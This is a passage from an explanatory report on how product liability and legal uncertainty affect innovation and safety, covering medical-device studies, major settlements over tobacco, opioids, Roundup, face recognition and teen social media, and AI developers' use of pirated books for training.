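The main weakness is that Viscusi and Moore compared different firms rather than following the same firms through a change in the law. Innovative companies may pay more for insurance because new products are harder to insure, which would produce the same correlation even if liability had no effect on research. Their measure also reflects both the amount of liability and uncertainty about it, since insurers charge extra for risks they can't estimate.

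A later study by Galasso and Luo, which they describe in a subsequent paper, found a similar effect. When states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, patenting of medical devices fell compared with other states. Doctors who worry less about being sued may be less willing to pay for devices that prevent injuries.

In the same paper, Galasso and Luo describe a case in which liability severely reduced innovation. In June 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants began to fall apart. Patients then sued DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars by supplying about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

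DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other suppliers followed. Galasso and Luo explain the decision with a simple model. Suppose that demand from implant makers is 1 − p when the price is p, and that each unit sold adds an expected liability cost of l. The supplier's profit is then:

(p − l)(1 − p)

The supplier's best price is (1 + l)/2, which leaves it a profit of (1 − l)²/4. As l rises from 0 to 0.5, the price rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and profit falls by three quarters. No implant maker will pay more than 1, so the supplier cannot make a profit once l exceeds 1, and it leaves. It loses little by leaving if it sells the same plastic to much larger industries.

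Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, the two products at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants was 36% lower than if it had kept pace with other devices. Patenting of the plastics did not fall.

The same decline could have come from patients' fear of implants or from implant makers' fear of being sued themselves. Galasso and Luo compared American firms with foreign ones, which sold to the same market but could buy plastic more easily abroad. The American firms' patenting fell further, which suggests that the loss of supplies was important. In 1998 Congress protected material suppliers from most of these suits, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later.

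DuPont's experience shows that a company can be right about the law and still find it too expensive to prove. Galasso and Luo suggest that AI is vulnerable to the same problem, because injured people may sue a larger supplier if a start-up goes bankrupt. A frontier developer that sells access to its model is in a position like DuPont's if it earns little from a risky use, such as companion apps built by other companies. It would lose much more by withdrawing its own main chatbot.

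Liability can also discourage new products that would be safer than old ones. According to a review from the Cato Institute, courts may be biased against unfamiliar risks. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) describes an experiment by Viscusi in which judges preferred older products with known hazards to new products with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average.

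### What firms do while lawsuits are pending

That 2024 paper studies the situation closest to that of a developer waiting for courts to decide. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. In that period, patients filed more than 215,000 claims against 16 of the companies in large groups of federal cases. Litigation over a product typically lasted about seven years. The researchers compared each company's applications to sell new devices during a lawsuit with its applications in other years, and with applications in product categories that had no litigation.

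A company that was sued at some point had about a 37% chance of submitting at least one new device of the kind at issue in a year without litigation, and about a 22% chance in a year with it, a relative drop of about 40%. Competitors that sold the same kind of device but had not been sued cut back about half as much. Neither group reduced its applications for other kinds of device. The sued companies' applications recovered from about the second year after the litigation ended.

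Applications stayed low until the litigation ended, however long it took. This suggests that companies were waiting for it to end, because if they had only needed time to design something safer, applications should have recovered during the longer lawsuits. Galasso and Luo give several possible reasons for waiting. Lawsuits take up money and managers' attention, a company may want to learn what safety standard the court or regulator will apply, and a new design can help plaintiffs argue that the old one was defective.

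That last reason applies to the ChatGPT cases in San Francisco, because in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the California Supreme Court allowed plaintiffs with strict liability claims to use a maker's later design changes as evidence. OpenAI therefore has some reason not to add a safeguard while the cases are pending. It has a stronger reason to add one if people are still being hurt, because each new injury could lead to another suit and OpenAI can update a chatbot far faster than a company can replace a hip implant.

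The companies continued their research during the pause in new products. Their overall patenting did not fall, and they filed more patents on safety during litigation. For devices they introduced during or after a lawsuit, deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of reported problems. However, Galasso and Luo could not calculate the chance of injury because they had no data on how many patients used each device.

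Lawsuits are not random, so the products that attracted them may already have had problems. When the researchers compared only very similar technologies, the estimated fall in new products was about half as large. They also checked the result using *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a Supreme Court decision that barred most state-law claims over devices that had passed the strictest federal review. Lawsuits over those devices fell compared with lawsuits over other high-risk devices, and an estimate based on this change again showed that litigation reduced new products.

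### Few studies isolate uncertainty

To isolate the effect of legal uncertainty, a study would need a legal change that made damages more predictable without changing their average. Courts and legislatures rarely make such changes, because settling a liability question also means deciding which side wins, which usually raises or lowers average damages.

Josh Lerner's research on cloud computing shows how legal uncertainty can affect investment. In August 2008, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the cable company Cablevision could let customers record programmes on its own servers. This reassured investors in other companies that stored customers' files. Investment in cloud computing then rose by 41% in the United States and 27% in Europe, which had no such ruling, according to Techdirt's *Study Shows How SOPA/PIPA Will Harm Investment In Key Innovations* (2011). American investment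 thus rose by about 11% relative to European investment.

The ruling made the law clearer but also made technology companies less likely to owe damages. The American industry might have grown faster even without it. A trade association for technology companies funded the 2011 study. Lerner and Rafert (2015), in *Lost in the Clouds*, added French and German decisions that went the other way. They present their results as evidence that investment depends on which side gets the legal rights, which does not show that investors value clarity regardless of who wins.

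The table shows how the amount of liability and the uncertainty about it changed in each study.

| Study | Amount of liability | Uncertainty about liability |
|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Moore, manufacturers | Higher for some firms than others | Not measured separately |
| Galasso and Luo, implant suppliers | Rose | Rose |
| Galasso and Luo, device lawsuits | Rose during litigation | Rose during litigation, then fell |
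| Helland and Tabarrok, old aircraft | Almost eliminated for makers | Almost eliminated for makers |
| Frakes and Gruber, military hospitals | None for some patients | None for the same patients |
| Lerner and Rafert, cloud computing | Fell in the United States | Fell in the United States |

None of these studies isolates the effect of uncertainty about liability. When the law changed, the amount of liability and the uncertainty about it usually moved in the same direction, so either could explain the result. The device lawsuits are the best hint that uncertainty has its own effect. Companies introduced fewer new products while a case was open, and the drop was similar whether they eventually won, lost or settled. New products recovered once the case ended, even if the company had agreed to pay. But few companies in the study lost, and the recovery could also have come from managers and money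 being freed for other work.

Secrecy makes the effects of legal uncertainty harder to study. Garber and Adams (1998) note that researchers can document trial verdicts, but that settlement terms are often confidential. Outsiders also can't see how likely a company's lawyers think it is to be held liable, which a study of uncertainty would need to measure.

### What people report and what they do

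Surveys usually suggest a larger response to liability than studies of behaviour do. In a 2005 survey by David Studdert and colleagues, 93% of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits said they practised defensive medicine. Frakes and Gruber found that the possibility of a lawsuit increased hospital spending by only about 5%. Both findings can be true, because even a doctor who orders just one unnecessary scan a month can honestly report practising defensive medicine, so the survey is a poor guide to how much doctors change their behaviour. Pennsylvania's doctors were also facing steep insurance premiums and had an interest in reform, which may have affected their answers.

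Surveys that ask executives whether liability has led them to abandon products have a similar weakness, because an executive who remembers one such product will answer yes even if the company launched fifty others. In 1988 the Conference Board, a business research group, reported that nearly half of the chief executives it surveyed said liability had led their companies to drop products, and about four in ten said they had decided against introducing one. When it had surveyed the risk managers of large companies a year earlier, most reported that liability added 1% or less to prices.

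A survey of companies that supplied implant materials matched events more closely. According to Galasso and Luo, about 60% said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. DuPont and Dow had in fact withdrawn, and implant patenting fell. The companies were describing their current sales policy, which customers could check, rather than the effects of liability in general.

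Interviews can reveal motives that statistics miss, but they rarely show what would have happened otherwise. For *Copyright and innovation* (2012), Carrier interviewed 31 chief executives, founders and vice-presidents who had worked in digital music around the time a court shut down Napster. According to Kuba's *Study* (2012), Carrier concluded that the decision reduced innovation and venture capital. Steven Marks, a lawyer for the record industry, disagreed in *Debunking the “Stifling Innovation” Myth*, pointing to the new music services and licensing deals that followed. He also criticised Carrier's "myriad anonymous assertions", as quoted in Carrier's reply (2013).

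Carrier had no comparison group, and the technology boom collapsed around the same time as the ruling, so investors would probably have pulled back anyway. Marks could count only the services that appeared, not those that nobody started. The case is still useful because the court made the law clearer for services like Napster while raising their expected liability. If Carrier's interviewees were right, clearer law did not reassure investors when it was unfavorable to them. Services that worked differently from Napster still had to guess whether the ruling applied to them.

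### Lawsuits as a source of information

Lawsuits can improve safety by revealing dangers, even if the threat of damages has little effect. According to the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Fact Sheet*, *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) found that private suits play a substantive role in car recalls. The Center, which campaigns for the right to sue, also says that confidential settlements and court orders can keep safety information hidden. A suit that comes before a recall did not necessarily cause it, since regulators may already have been investigating the same defect.

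A recall can sometimes be clearly linked to a lawsuit. An engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a 2010 crash, discovered that General Motors had quietly changed a faulty ignition switch, and the company began recalling cars in 2014. Such discoveries depend on plaintiffs pursuing their cases long enough to obtain evidence.

Information about harm also leads to lawsuits. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration let makers of some medical devices report problems in bulk to a database that the public could not see, and it received 5.8 million reports this way. Galasso and Luo found that a device with more public reports was more likely to attract litigation, while additional hidden reports made no difference. This supports Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages companies from disclosing risks. It also suggests confidential reporting to regulators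 as a compromise, since companies have less to fear from it. California's Senate Bill 53 takes that approach by exempting developers' reports of serious incidents from the state's public records law. However, injured users may then never learn about evidence that would help them sue.

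## Mass lawsuits that ended in settlements

Statistics on thousands of claims show that companies hold back new products while a case is open, but not which part of a settlement changed a company's conduct or whether the company later reversed the change. Five well-known groups of lawsuits provide that detail: those over cigarettes, opioid painkillers, the weedkiller Roundup, Facebook's face recognition, and teenagers' use of social media. In each, companies paid hundreds of millions or billions of dollars while an important legal question was still open. The cases differ in what the defendants changed, whether a settlement required it, and how long the change lasted.

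Famous cases are a biased sample. They involved unusually large sums, and in most of them state governments sued as well as private plaintiffs. States can insist on changes in conduct, so these cases probably make such changes look more common than they are after an ordinary private settlement. The sample is also biased in the opposite direction, because it leaves out companies that fixed a danger after the first lawyer's letter, which are the cases where the threat of liability worked best.

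### Cigarettes

For about forty years, cigarette makers won or outlasted almost every suit that smokers brought, often by arguing that smokers had accepted the risk. In 1994 Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers, and other states followed. The legal basis for these suits was doubtful, and in 1999 several federal appeals courts rejected similar claims by union health funds. By then the companies had settled with every state, four of them separately and the other 46 through the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998.

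Under that agreement, the four largest manufacturers promised about $206 billion over 25 years, with further payments after that. They also gave up billboards, cartoon characters, branded clothing and paid appearances in films. The restrictions have no end date, and state attorneys general can enforce them in court. In 2002 a California judge fined R.J. Reynolds $20 million for magazine advertising that reached teenagers.

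The tobacco companies obeyed the settlement's specific bans and spent more on other marketing. According to the Federal Trade Commission's cigarette reports, spending on outdoor advertising fell from about $295 million in 1998 to less than $10 million in 2000. Total spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to about $15 billion in 2003, with 71% of the 2003 total going to discounts. *The Master Settlement Agreement with the Tobacco Industry and Cigarette Advertising in Magazines* (King and Siegel, 2001) found that advertising spending for youth brands in magazines with many young readers was $58.5 million in 1998 and $59.6 million in 2000, after adjusting for inflation.

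Manufacturers also raised the price of cigarettes by 45 cents a pack, or 21%, in the month they signed, although the agreement set no price. Their yearly payments increase with the number of cigarettes they sell, so the agreement works much like a tax. A fixed fine would not have had this effect, because it would not have changed the most profitable price unless it drove the firm out of business.

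The rise in cigarette prices after the 1998 tobacco settlement reduced smoking among pregnant women less than economists expected. Earlier research implied that a 45-cent rise would cut smoking in pregnancy by 7% to 21%. Levy and Meara (2006), in *The effect of the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement on prenatal smoking*, used records of 9.8 million births and found a much smaller fall after allowing for the existing downward trend.

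The settlement money also paid for a national campaign called "truth", which showed teenagers how the industry had marketed to them. Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared places where the advertisements ran more and less often, and estimated that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in student smoking from 25.3% in 1999 to 18% in 2002. Tax increases and other state programmes were also pushing smoking down, and the effects are hard to separate.

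The settlement also required the tobacco companies to put their internal documents from the litigation online. The University of California, San Francisco now keeps an archive of more than 14 million industry documents. Internal documents were central to a federal judge's 2006 ruling that the companies had deceived the public for decades. The companies can't take the documents back, even if they change their strategy.

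The agreement's main gap was new products such as electronic cigarettes, which hardly existed in 1998. In a 2019 federal survey, 27.5% of American high school students said they had used one in the past month. The states had to seek a new settlement, and in 2022 the e-cigarette maker Juul agreed to pay 33 states and Puerto Rico about $440 million and accept limits on its marketing.

### Opioids

Thousands of states, counties and cities sued the companies that made, distributed and dispensed opioid painkillers. Many relied on public nuisance, an old doctrine that courts had mostly applied to things like blocked roads and polluted water. Judges disagreed about whether it could cover the sale of a legal drug. In November 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. The same month, a federal jury in Ohio found the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens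 and Walmart liable, and a judge later ordered them to pay about $650 million. In December 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court held that state law barred such claims.

Most of the large defendants had settled by then. In agreements that became final in 2022, the distributors McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $5 billion. The three pharmacy chains agreed to pay more than $13 billion in total.

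The distributors must also limit how much of each controlled drug a pharmacy can order, and block and report orders above the limit. Sales staff may not influence those decisions. A pharmacy that one distributor had cut off could previously turn to another, so the three companies must send their data to an independent clearinghouse that can see a pharmacy's combined orders. Most of these terms run for ten years. The pharmacy chains must check prescriptions for warning signs and share data on suspicious ones.

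Federal rules had required distributors to report suspicious orders since the 1970s, but earlier settlements had not made them comply. McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 over claims that it had failed to report such orders, and promised to improve. In 2017 it paid $150 million over similar failures. The later agreements involve far more money and let outsiders compare what the company reports with what it shipped.

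Most of the fall in US opioid prescribing came before the national settlements, so they deserve limited credit for it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 81.3 opioid prescriptions per 100 Americans in 2012, 43.3 in 2020 and 37.5 in 2023. By the time of the settlements, doctors had new guidelines, states had passed limits on prescribing, and the suits themselves had brought years of bad publicity. Overdose deaths kept rising until the early 2020s because illegally made fentanyl had replaced prescription drugs.

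Some patients may now get too little treatment. The New York Times reported in March 2023 that pharmacists were struggling to obtain several controlled drugs, including the opioid addiction treatment buprenorphine, because distributors were blocking orders under limits they didn't reveal to the pharmacies. Calfee and Craswell's model predicts this overcaution. A distributor may face a penalty for shipping a suspicious order, but it loses only a small sale if it refuses a legitimate one, and the patient bears most of the harm.

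The best measurements of harm from cutting back opioids cover decisions doctors made before the settlements. *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis* (Agnoli et al., 2021) followed 113,618 patients on stable, high doses of opioids. After doctors began reducing the dose, patients had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 otherwise. They had 7.6 mental health crises per 100 person-years, compared with 3.3 otherwise. Doctors may have reduced doses for patients who were already getting into difficulty, so the study can't prove that the reductions caused the harm.

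### Roundup

In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, as probably carcinogenic. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed. Bayer bought Roundup's maker, Monsanto, in June 2018, two months before a California jury awarded $289 million to a school groundskeeper with cancer. In 2019 another jury awarded a couple more than $2 billion. Judges reduced both awards sharply, but the number of claims kept growing.

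In June 2020 Bayer agreed to pay $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, mostly to settle about three quarters of roughly 125,000 claims over glyphosate. It admitted no fault and did not add a cancer warning. The plaintiffs complained mainly that the warning was missing, but the EPA had announced in 2019 that it would not approve a label saying that glyphosate causes cancer.

A year later, in July 2021, Bayer announced a larger change, which no settlement required. From 2023 it would replace glyphosate in its American home-garden products, "exclusively to manage litigation risk and not because of any safety concerns". More than 90% of recent claims came from people who had used Roundup at home, so Bayer could prevent most future claims by giving up a small part of its business. It kept selling glyphosate to farmers, who used far more of it.

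The withdrawal reduced Bayer's exposure to lawsuits, but it may not have made gardeners safer. The company replaced glyphosate with other weedkillers, including diquat. In 2024 the campaign group Friends of the Earth compared the ingredients and rated the new products, on average, 45 times as toxic as the old ones in long-term exposure. A campaign group's rating is weak evidence of how many people a product will injure. But Bayer had said it made the change because of the risk of lawsuits over glyphosate, which is different from the risk to users.

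Federal appeals courts had disagreed on whether federal pesticide law overrides state-law claims over missing warnings. The Ninth and Eleventh Circuits had let such claims proceed, as had state courts in California and Oregon, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026). In February 2026 Monsanto proposed to pay up to $7.25 billion over as many as 21 years to settle current and future claims, although the Supreme Court had already agreed to decide the question.

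A Missouri jury awarded John Durnell $1.25 million because Roundup carried no cancer warning. On 25 June 2026, in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that federal law bars such a claim when the EPA has registered a pesticide and approved its label without requiring the warning (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Durnell's claim failed because, in the Court's words, it "would require Monsanto to add a cancer warning" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026). The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to apply to other products covered by similar federal statutes, such as cosmetics and over-the-counter drugs.

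Bayer had therefore paid billions of dollars to settle claims that mostly depended on a legal theory the Supreme Court later rejected. Uncertainty led Bayer both to settle and to change its garden products, since a company sure of winning in 2026 would have had less reason to do either. The ruling did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer, but it removed much of the litigation risk that Bayer had given as its only reason for leaving the home-garden market.

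### Facebook's face recognition

Facebook used to suggest the names of people in photos its users uploaded. The software turned each face into a template, a set of numbers it could match against other photos. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before they collect such data. It lets people sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Illinois users sued Facebook under it in 2015.

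The lawsuit over Facebook's photo-tagging software covered about 6.9 million people, so even one violation per person could have cost the company between $7 billion and $35 billion. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed as a class action. Facebook agreed to pay $550 million in January 2020, and raised the sum to $650 million after the judge questioned whether the first offer was enough. That is about $94 per class member, less than a tenth of the statutory minimum for one violation. Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the software had broken the law.

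The settlement required Facebook to turn face recognition off for users who had not agreed to it and to delete class members' templates unless they consented, but it let the company keep the technology. In November 2021 Facebook, newly renamed Meta, announced that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion people's templates, even though more than a third of its daily users had opted in. The company said that regulators had not yet provided clear rules and that, "amid this ongoing uncertainty", it would limit face recognition to a narrow set of uses.

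This is one of the few cases in which a large technology company publicly gave legal uncertainty as a reason to withdraw a widely used feature. Meta may have had other reasons. Two months earlier, a former employee, Frances Haugen, had begun leaking internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers, and Meta needed good publicity. The shutdown also cost little, because photo tagging was not an important source of revenue. It did not end Meta's liability for its past use of the feature. Texas sued over that use in 2022, and Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion.

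In October 2024, three months after the Texas settlement, Meta began using face recognition again, in tests meant to catch advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces and to help people recover locked accounts. It promised to delete the face data after each comparison. Reuters reported that Meta would leave out Britain, the European Union, South Korea, Illinois and Texas, where it lacked regulatory clearance. Meta extended the tests to Britain and the European Union in 2025. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was planning to let wearers of its smart glasses identify people they meet, a much more intrusive use than tagging friends in photographs.

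Meta had the same technology everywhere but withheld it where the legal risk was greatest, which is stronger evidence than its announcement. The law made Meta more careful in those places, but only while it thought the risk was high.

### Social media and teenagers

The suits over teenagers' use of social media had produced one verdict for an injured user by early December 2026. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent towards a young woman who had used their platforms compulsively since childhood. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). A juror explained the punitive award by saying "We wanted them to feel it" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026).

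Meta's share is $4.2 million. Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* gives the company's 2025 revenue as $201 billion, or about $4.2 million every eleven minutes. The verdict matters because thousands of similar suits are pending. The trial judge refused to overturn it in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) and its report on YouTube's appeal. The appeals could set a precedent on whether Section 230 and the First Amendment protect features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

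The next test cases produced no verdicts. Two more teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen settled with all the companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). The second Los Angeles trial, which concerned two other teenagers, began in late October. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both. Meta settled with one just before the trial and the other during it, and Snap settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). The theory of strategic settlement predicts this pattern, but the companies may simply have wanted to avoid another month of testimony about sick children.

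State governments have won or negotiated far larger sums. In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators. In August, a court there ordered it to pay $567 million to address harm to young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). In October, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty in a separate case, after a jury found that Meta had misled users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta plans to appeal the penalty, which is more than 4,000 times the Los Angeles award and was for misleading statements rather than injuries.

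Meta settled with most of the other states on 26 August, in the second week of a trial in which four states were seeking about $200 billion. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories and is worth up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Spread over ten years, $17.1 billion is about $1.7 billion a year, which is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

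The product changes may cost Meta more than the payment. The California Attorney General's office lists them in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Users under 18 get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits. Meta must also improve its age checks, hide the number of likes from these users, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed that doesn't use their personal data. An independent auditor will have access to the company's information and can take concerns to the attorneys general.

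Part of the agreement deals with the competitive disadvantage Meta could face if it is more careful than its rivals. According to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026), Meta will withhold about $5.3 billion unless Google and TikTok adopt similar time limits, night blocks and age checks and each pay a similar amount. If they join, Meta's daily limit for teenagers drops to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours. Meta (2026) has publicly urged both companies to accept, even though it would then have to pay the $5.3 billion. It may value equal restrictions more than the money, or it may expect them to refuse.

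It is too early to know whether the agreement will work. All its deadlines run from 27 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), and most of the changes were not yet due in early December. Meta's obligations end after ten years. Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group The Tech Oversight Project, told Newsday that only Congress could make the protections permanent and extend them to every platform.

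Earlier voluntary changes give some reason for doubt. In 2023 TikTok introduced a default limit of one hour a day for teenagers, who could continue by entering a passcode. In TikTok's own tests, the limit cut average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, NPR reported in 2024, citing passages that Kentucky had failed to redact properly in its complaint. Meta launched Teen Accounts on Instagram in September 2024, eleven months after the states sued. For *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a group that included Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers. The group rated 30 of them ineffective or no longer available and found only eight that worked fully. Meta disputed the findings, and Béjar has testified against the company, but outsiders can repeat such tests, which makes them better evidence than a company's announcements.

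The suits also showed how legal risk can affect a company's research. According to court filings made public in November 2025, Meta ran a study called Project Mercury in 2020 on people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram. After a week, they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. The company says the method was flawed, which is possible, because participants who expect to feel better without social media may say that they do.

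In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia examined advice from Meta's lawyers and ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect it. She found enough evidence that the lawyers had told researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. Meta replied that these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings. If the judge is right, this is direct evidence for Ramakrishnan's argument that liability discourages companies from investigating risks. Litigation revealed Meta's research, but the company seems to have produced less of it because it feared being sued.

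### Which changes lasted

| Litigation | Legal question left open | What the defendants changed | Did a settlement require it? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Whether states could recover the cost of treating smokers | Ended billboards and cartoons; raised prices | Advertising, yes; prices, only indirectly | Yes, but spending moved to discounts |
| Opioids | Whether selling a legal drug can be a public nuisance | Order limits and shared data | Yes | Still in force; most terms last ten years |
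| Roundup | Whether federal law bars warning claims (answered in 2026) | Replaced glyphosate in home products | No | Began in 2023; the stated reason is now weaker |
| Face recognition | Whether photo tagging broke Illinois law | Asked for consent, then shut the system down | Consent, yes; shutdown, no | Meta returned to the technology within three years |
| Social media | Whether the companies' defences cover design features | Time limits, night blocks, an auditor | Yes | Too early to tell; terms last ten years |

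The most durable changes were specific promises that an outsider could check and enforce in court. Anyone could see whether a billboard advertised cigarettes, but McKesson's 2008 promise to report suspicious orders depended largely on the company's own judgment of what was suspicious, and it had to pay again nine years later. A company can still keep a specific promise exactly and pursue the same customers another way, as the cigarette makers did with discounts. The tobacco agreement was stronger where it raised the cost of each sale, because the manufacturers could not avoid that by moving their advertising.

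Companies kept voluntary changes only as long as they had a reason to. Meta could bring back face recognition because it had kept the expertise and didn't need permission in most places. Bayer would find it harder to reverse its change because it had rebuilt a product line and told millions of gardeners about it. Ease of reversal matters for AI because a developer can add or remove a safeguard with a software update, often without users noticing.

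Public documents gave researchers, other plaintiffs and regulators evidence that they could not have obtained on their own. Private settlements, such as those with the Character.AI families, usually keep such evidence from them.

### How closely the cases resemble AI

The social media suits most closely resemble the injury claims against chatbot developers. Google is a defendant in both, the plaintiffs describe similar harm to young people, and the companies raise many of the same defences. Section 230 should protect chatbot developers less than it protects platforms, and a chat log gives a jury more concrete evidence than years of scrolling. But the platforms faced thousands of plaintiffs before they agreed to court-enforced limits, while OpenAI faced dozens in the California group. The October penalty against Meta suggests that the states' deception suits against OpenAI could put more money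 at risk than the families' suits.

The opioid distributors resemble a developer that sells access to its model and watches for misuse. An attacker banned by one developer can go to another, much as a pharmacy could switch distributors, so a clearinghouse for suspicious accounts might help. But federal law limits who may sell opioids, while anyone can download a model once its developer has published the weights. Monitoring on these terms would also block some harmless users, just as the order limits blocked some legitimate prescriptions.

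The cigarette and Roundup cases are less similar to lawsuits over chatbots. A payment tied to sales raised the price of cigarettes, but most people use chatbots for free, so a developer facing such a payment might add advertising or usage limits rather than raise prices. Monsanto won in the Supreme Court because a federal agency had approved its label, and no agency approves chatbots. A developer could get similar protection only if Congress passed a law that set federal requirements and overrode state claims. The ruling gives developers a reason to lobby for such a law, particularly if the federal requirements are easy to meet.

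In all five cases, the harm to smokers, patients and teenagers happened over years rather than in a single catastrophe. This gave plaintiffs time to find evidence and companies repeated chances to change course under pressure. The tobacco companies faced lawsuits for more than four decades before accepting the limits in the 1998 settlement. A developer whose model helps someone release a pathogen would face its first lawsuit over that kind of harm after the worst of it had happened.

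## What developers changed in how they obtain training data

The companies in those five groups of lawsuits seldom revealed what they had thought about the legal risk before anyone sued. AI developers have revealed more of their thinking about training data, because copyright suits put their internal messages into public court files.

A US copyright owner who registered a work in time can sue over unauthorised copying and ask for statutory damages instead of proving a financial loss. These damages are normally between $750 and $30,000 per work, but can reach $150,000 if the copying was wilful. A developer's main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. They are more likely to find a use fair if it is "transformative", meaning that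 it does something new with the work rather than replacing it.

### Shadow libraries before the lawsuits

Anthropic began collecting pirated books soon after its founding in January 2021. According to the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 pirated books, that January or February. In June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a shadow library, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

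Cost may also have influenced Anthropic's decision to use pirated books rather than buy them. At an assumed $20 to buy and scan each used book, five million books would have cost $100 million, most of the $124 million Anthropic raised in May 2021. A company that small also could not have paid damages in the billions. Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept the files.

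Meta's staff discussed the legal risk openly. According to *Meta Employees Debated Using Copyrighted Books for AI Training, Court Documents Reveal*, a research engineer recommended an "ask forgiveness, not permission" approach in a February 2023 chat. He proposed buying ordinary e-books instead of negotiating with publishers, and argued that many start-ups were probably already using pirated books. In Molleman and colleagues' experiment, a rival's conduct served as a similar excuse. Another Meta engineer wrote that torrenting (downloading through a file-sharing network) "from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right", Law360 reported.

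Meta also tried to license books but gave up because this was harder than it had expected, according to the US Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. A message that The Atlantic published in March 2025 suggests another motive. In it, a Meta engineering director warned colleagues that if the company licensed even one book, it could no longer rely on its fair use strategy. Both explanations could be true, and one director's message does not prove why Meta gave up on licensing.

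Meta continued to torrent books after the writer Richard Kadrey and others sued it in July 2023. That October, it told the Copyright Office that courts had refused to approve "more exploitative technologies, like unauthorized file sharing", but in 2024 it torrented books through Anna's Archive, a search engine for shadow libraries. *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) says that Meta took tens of millions of pirated works in all. File-sharing software usually uploads while it downloads, and Meta's own expert estimated that other users could have received over 40 terabytes from the company.

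OpenAI was more cautious about books from LibGen. It deleted two sets of them in 2022, before it released ChatGPT and any author had sued. The authors now suing the company say that it feared litigation. OpenAI at first said that it had stopped using the data, then claimed that its reasons for deleting the books were legally privileged. But The New York Times, which is also suing the company, reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos, although some employees worried that this broke YouTube's rules.

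### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on each way the company had used their books. He found that training language models on them was fair use, and compared the models to readers who learn to write from what they have read. The writers had not alleged that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave users copies of their work, and Alsup wrote that the case would be different if they had. He found that scanning purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic destroyed each print copy and kept one digital copy in its place.

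Judge Alsup did not excuse Anthropic's pirated library. Anthropic had kept books it had decided never to use for training, so he treated building the library as a separate use that needed its own justification. He ordered a trial on damages and added that buying a book later would not cancel liability for having pirated it.

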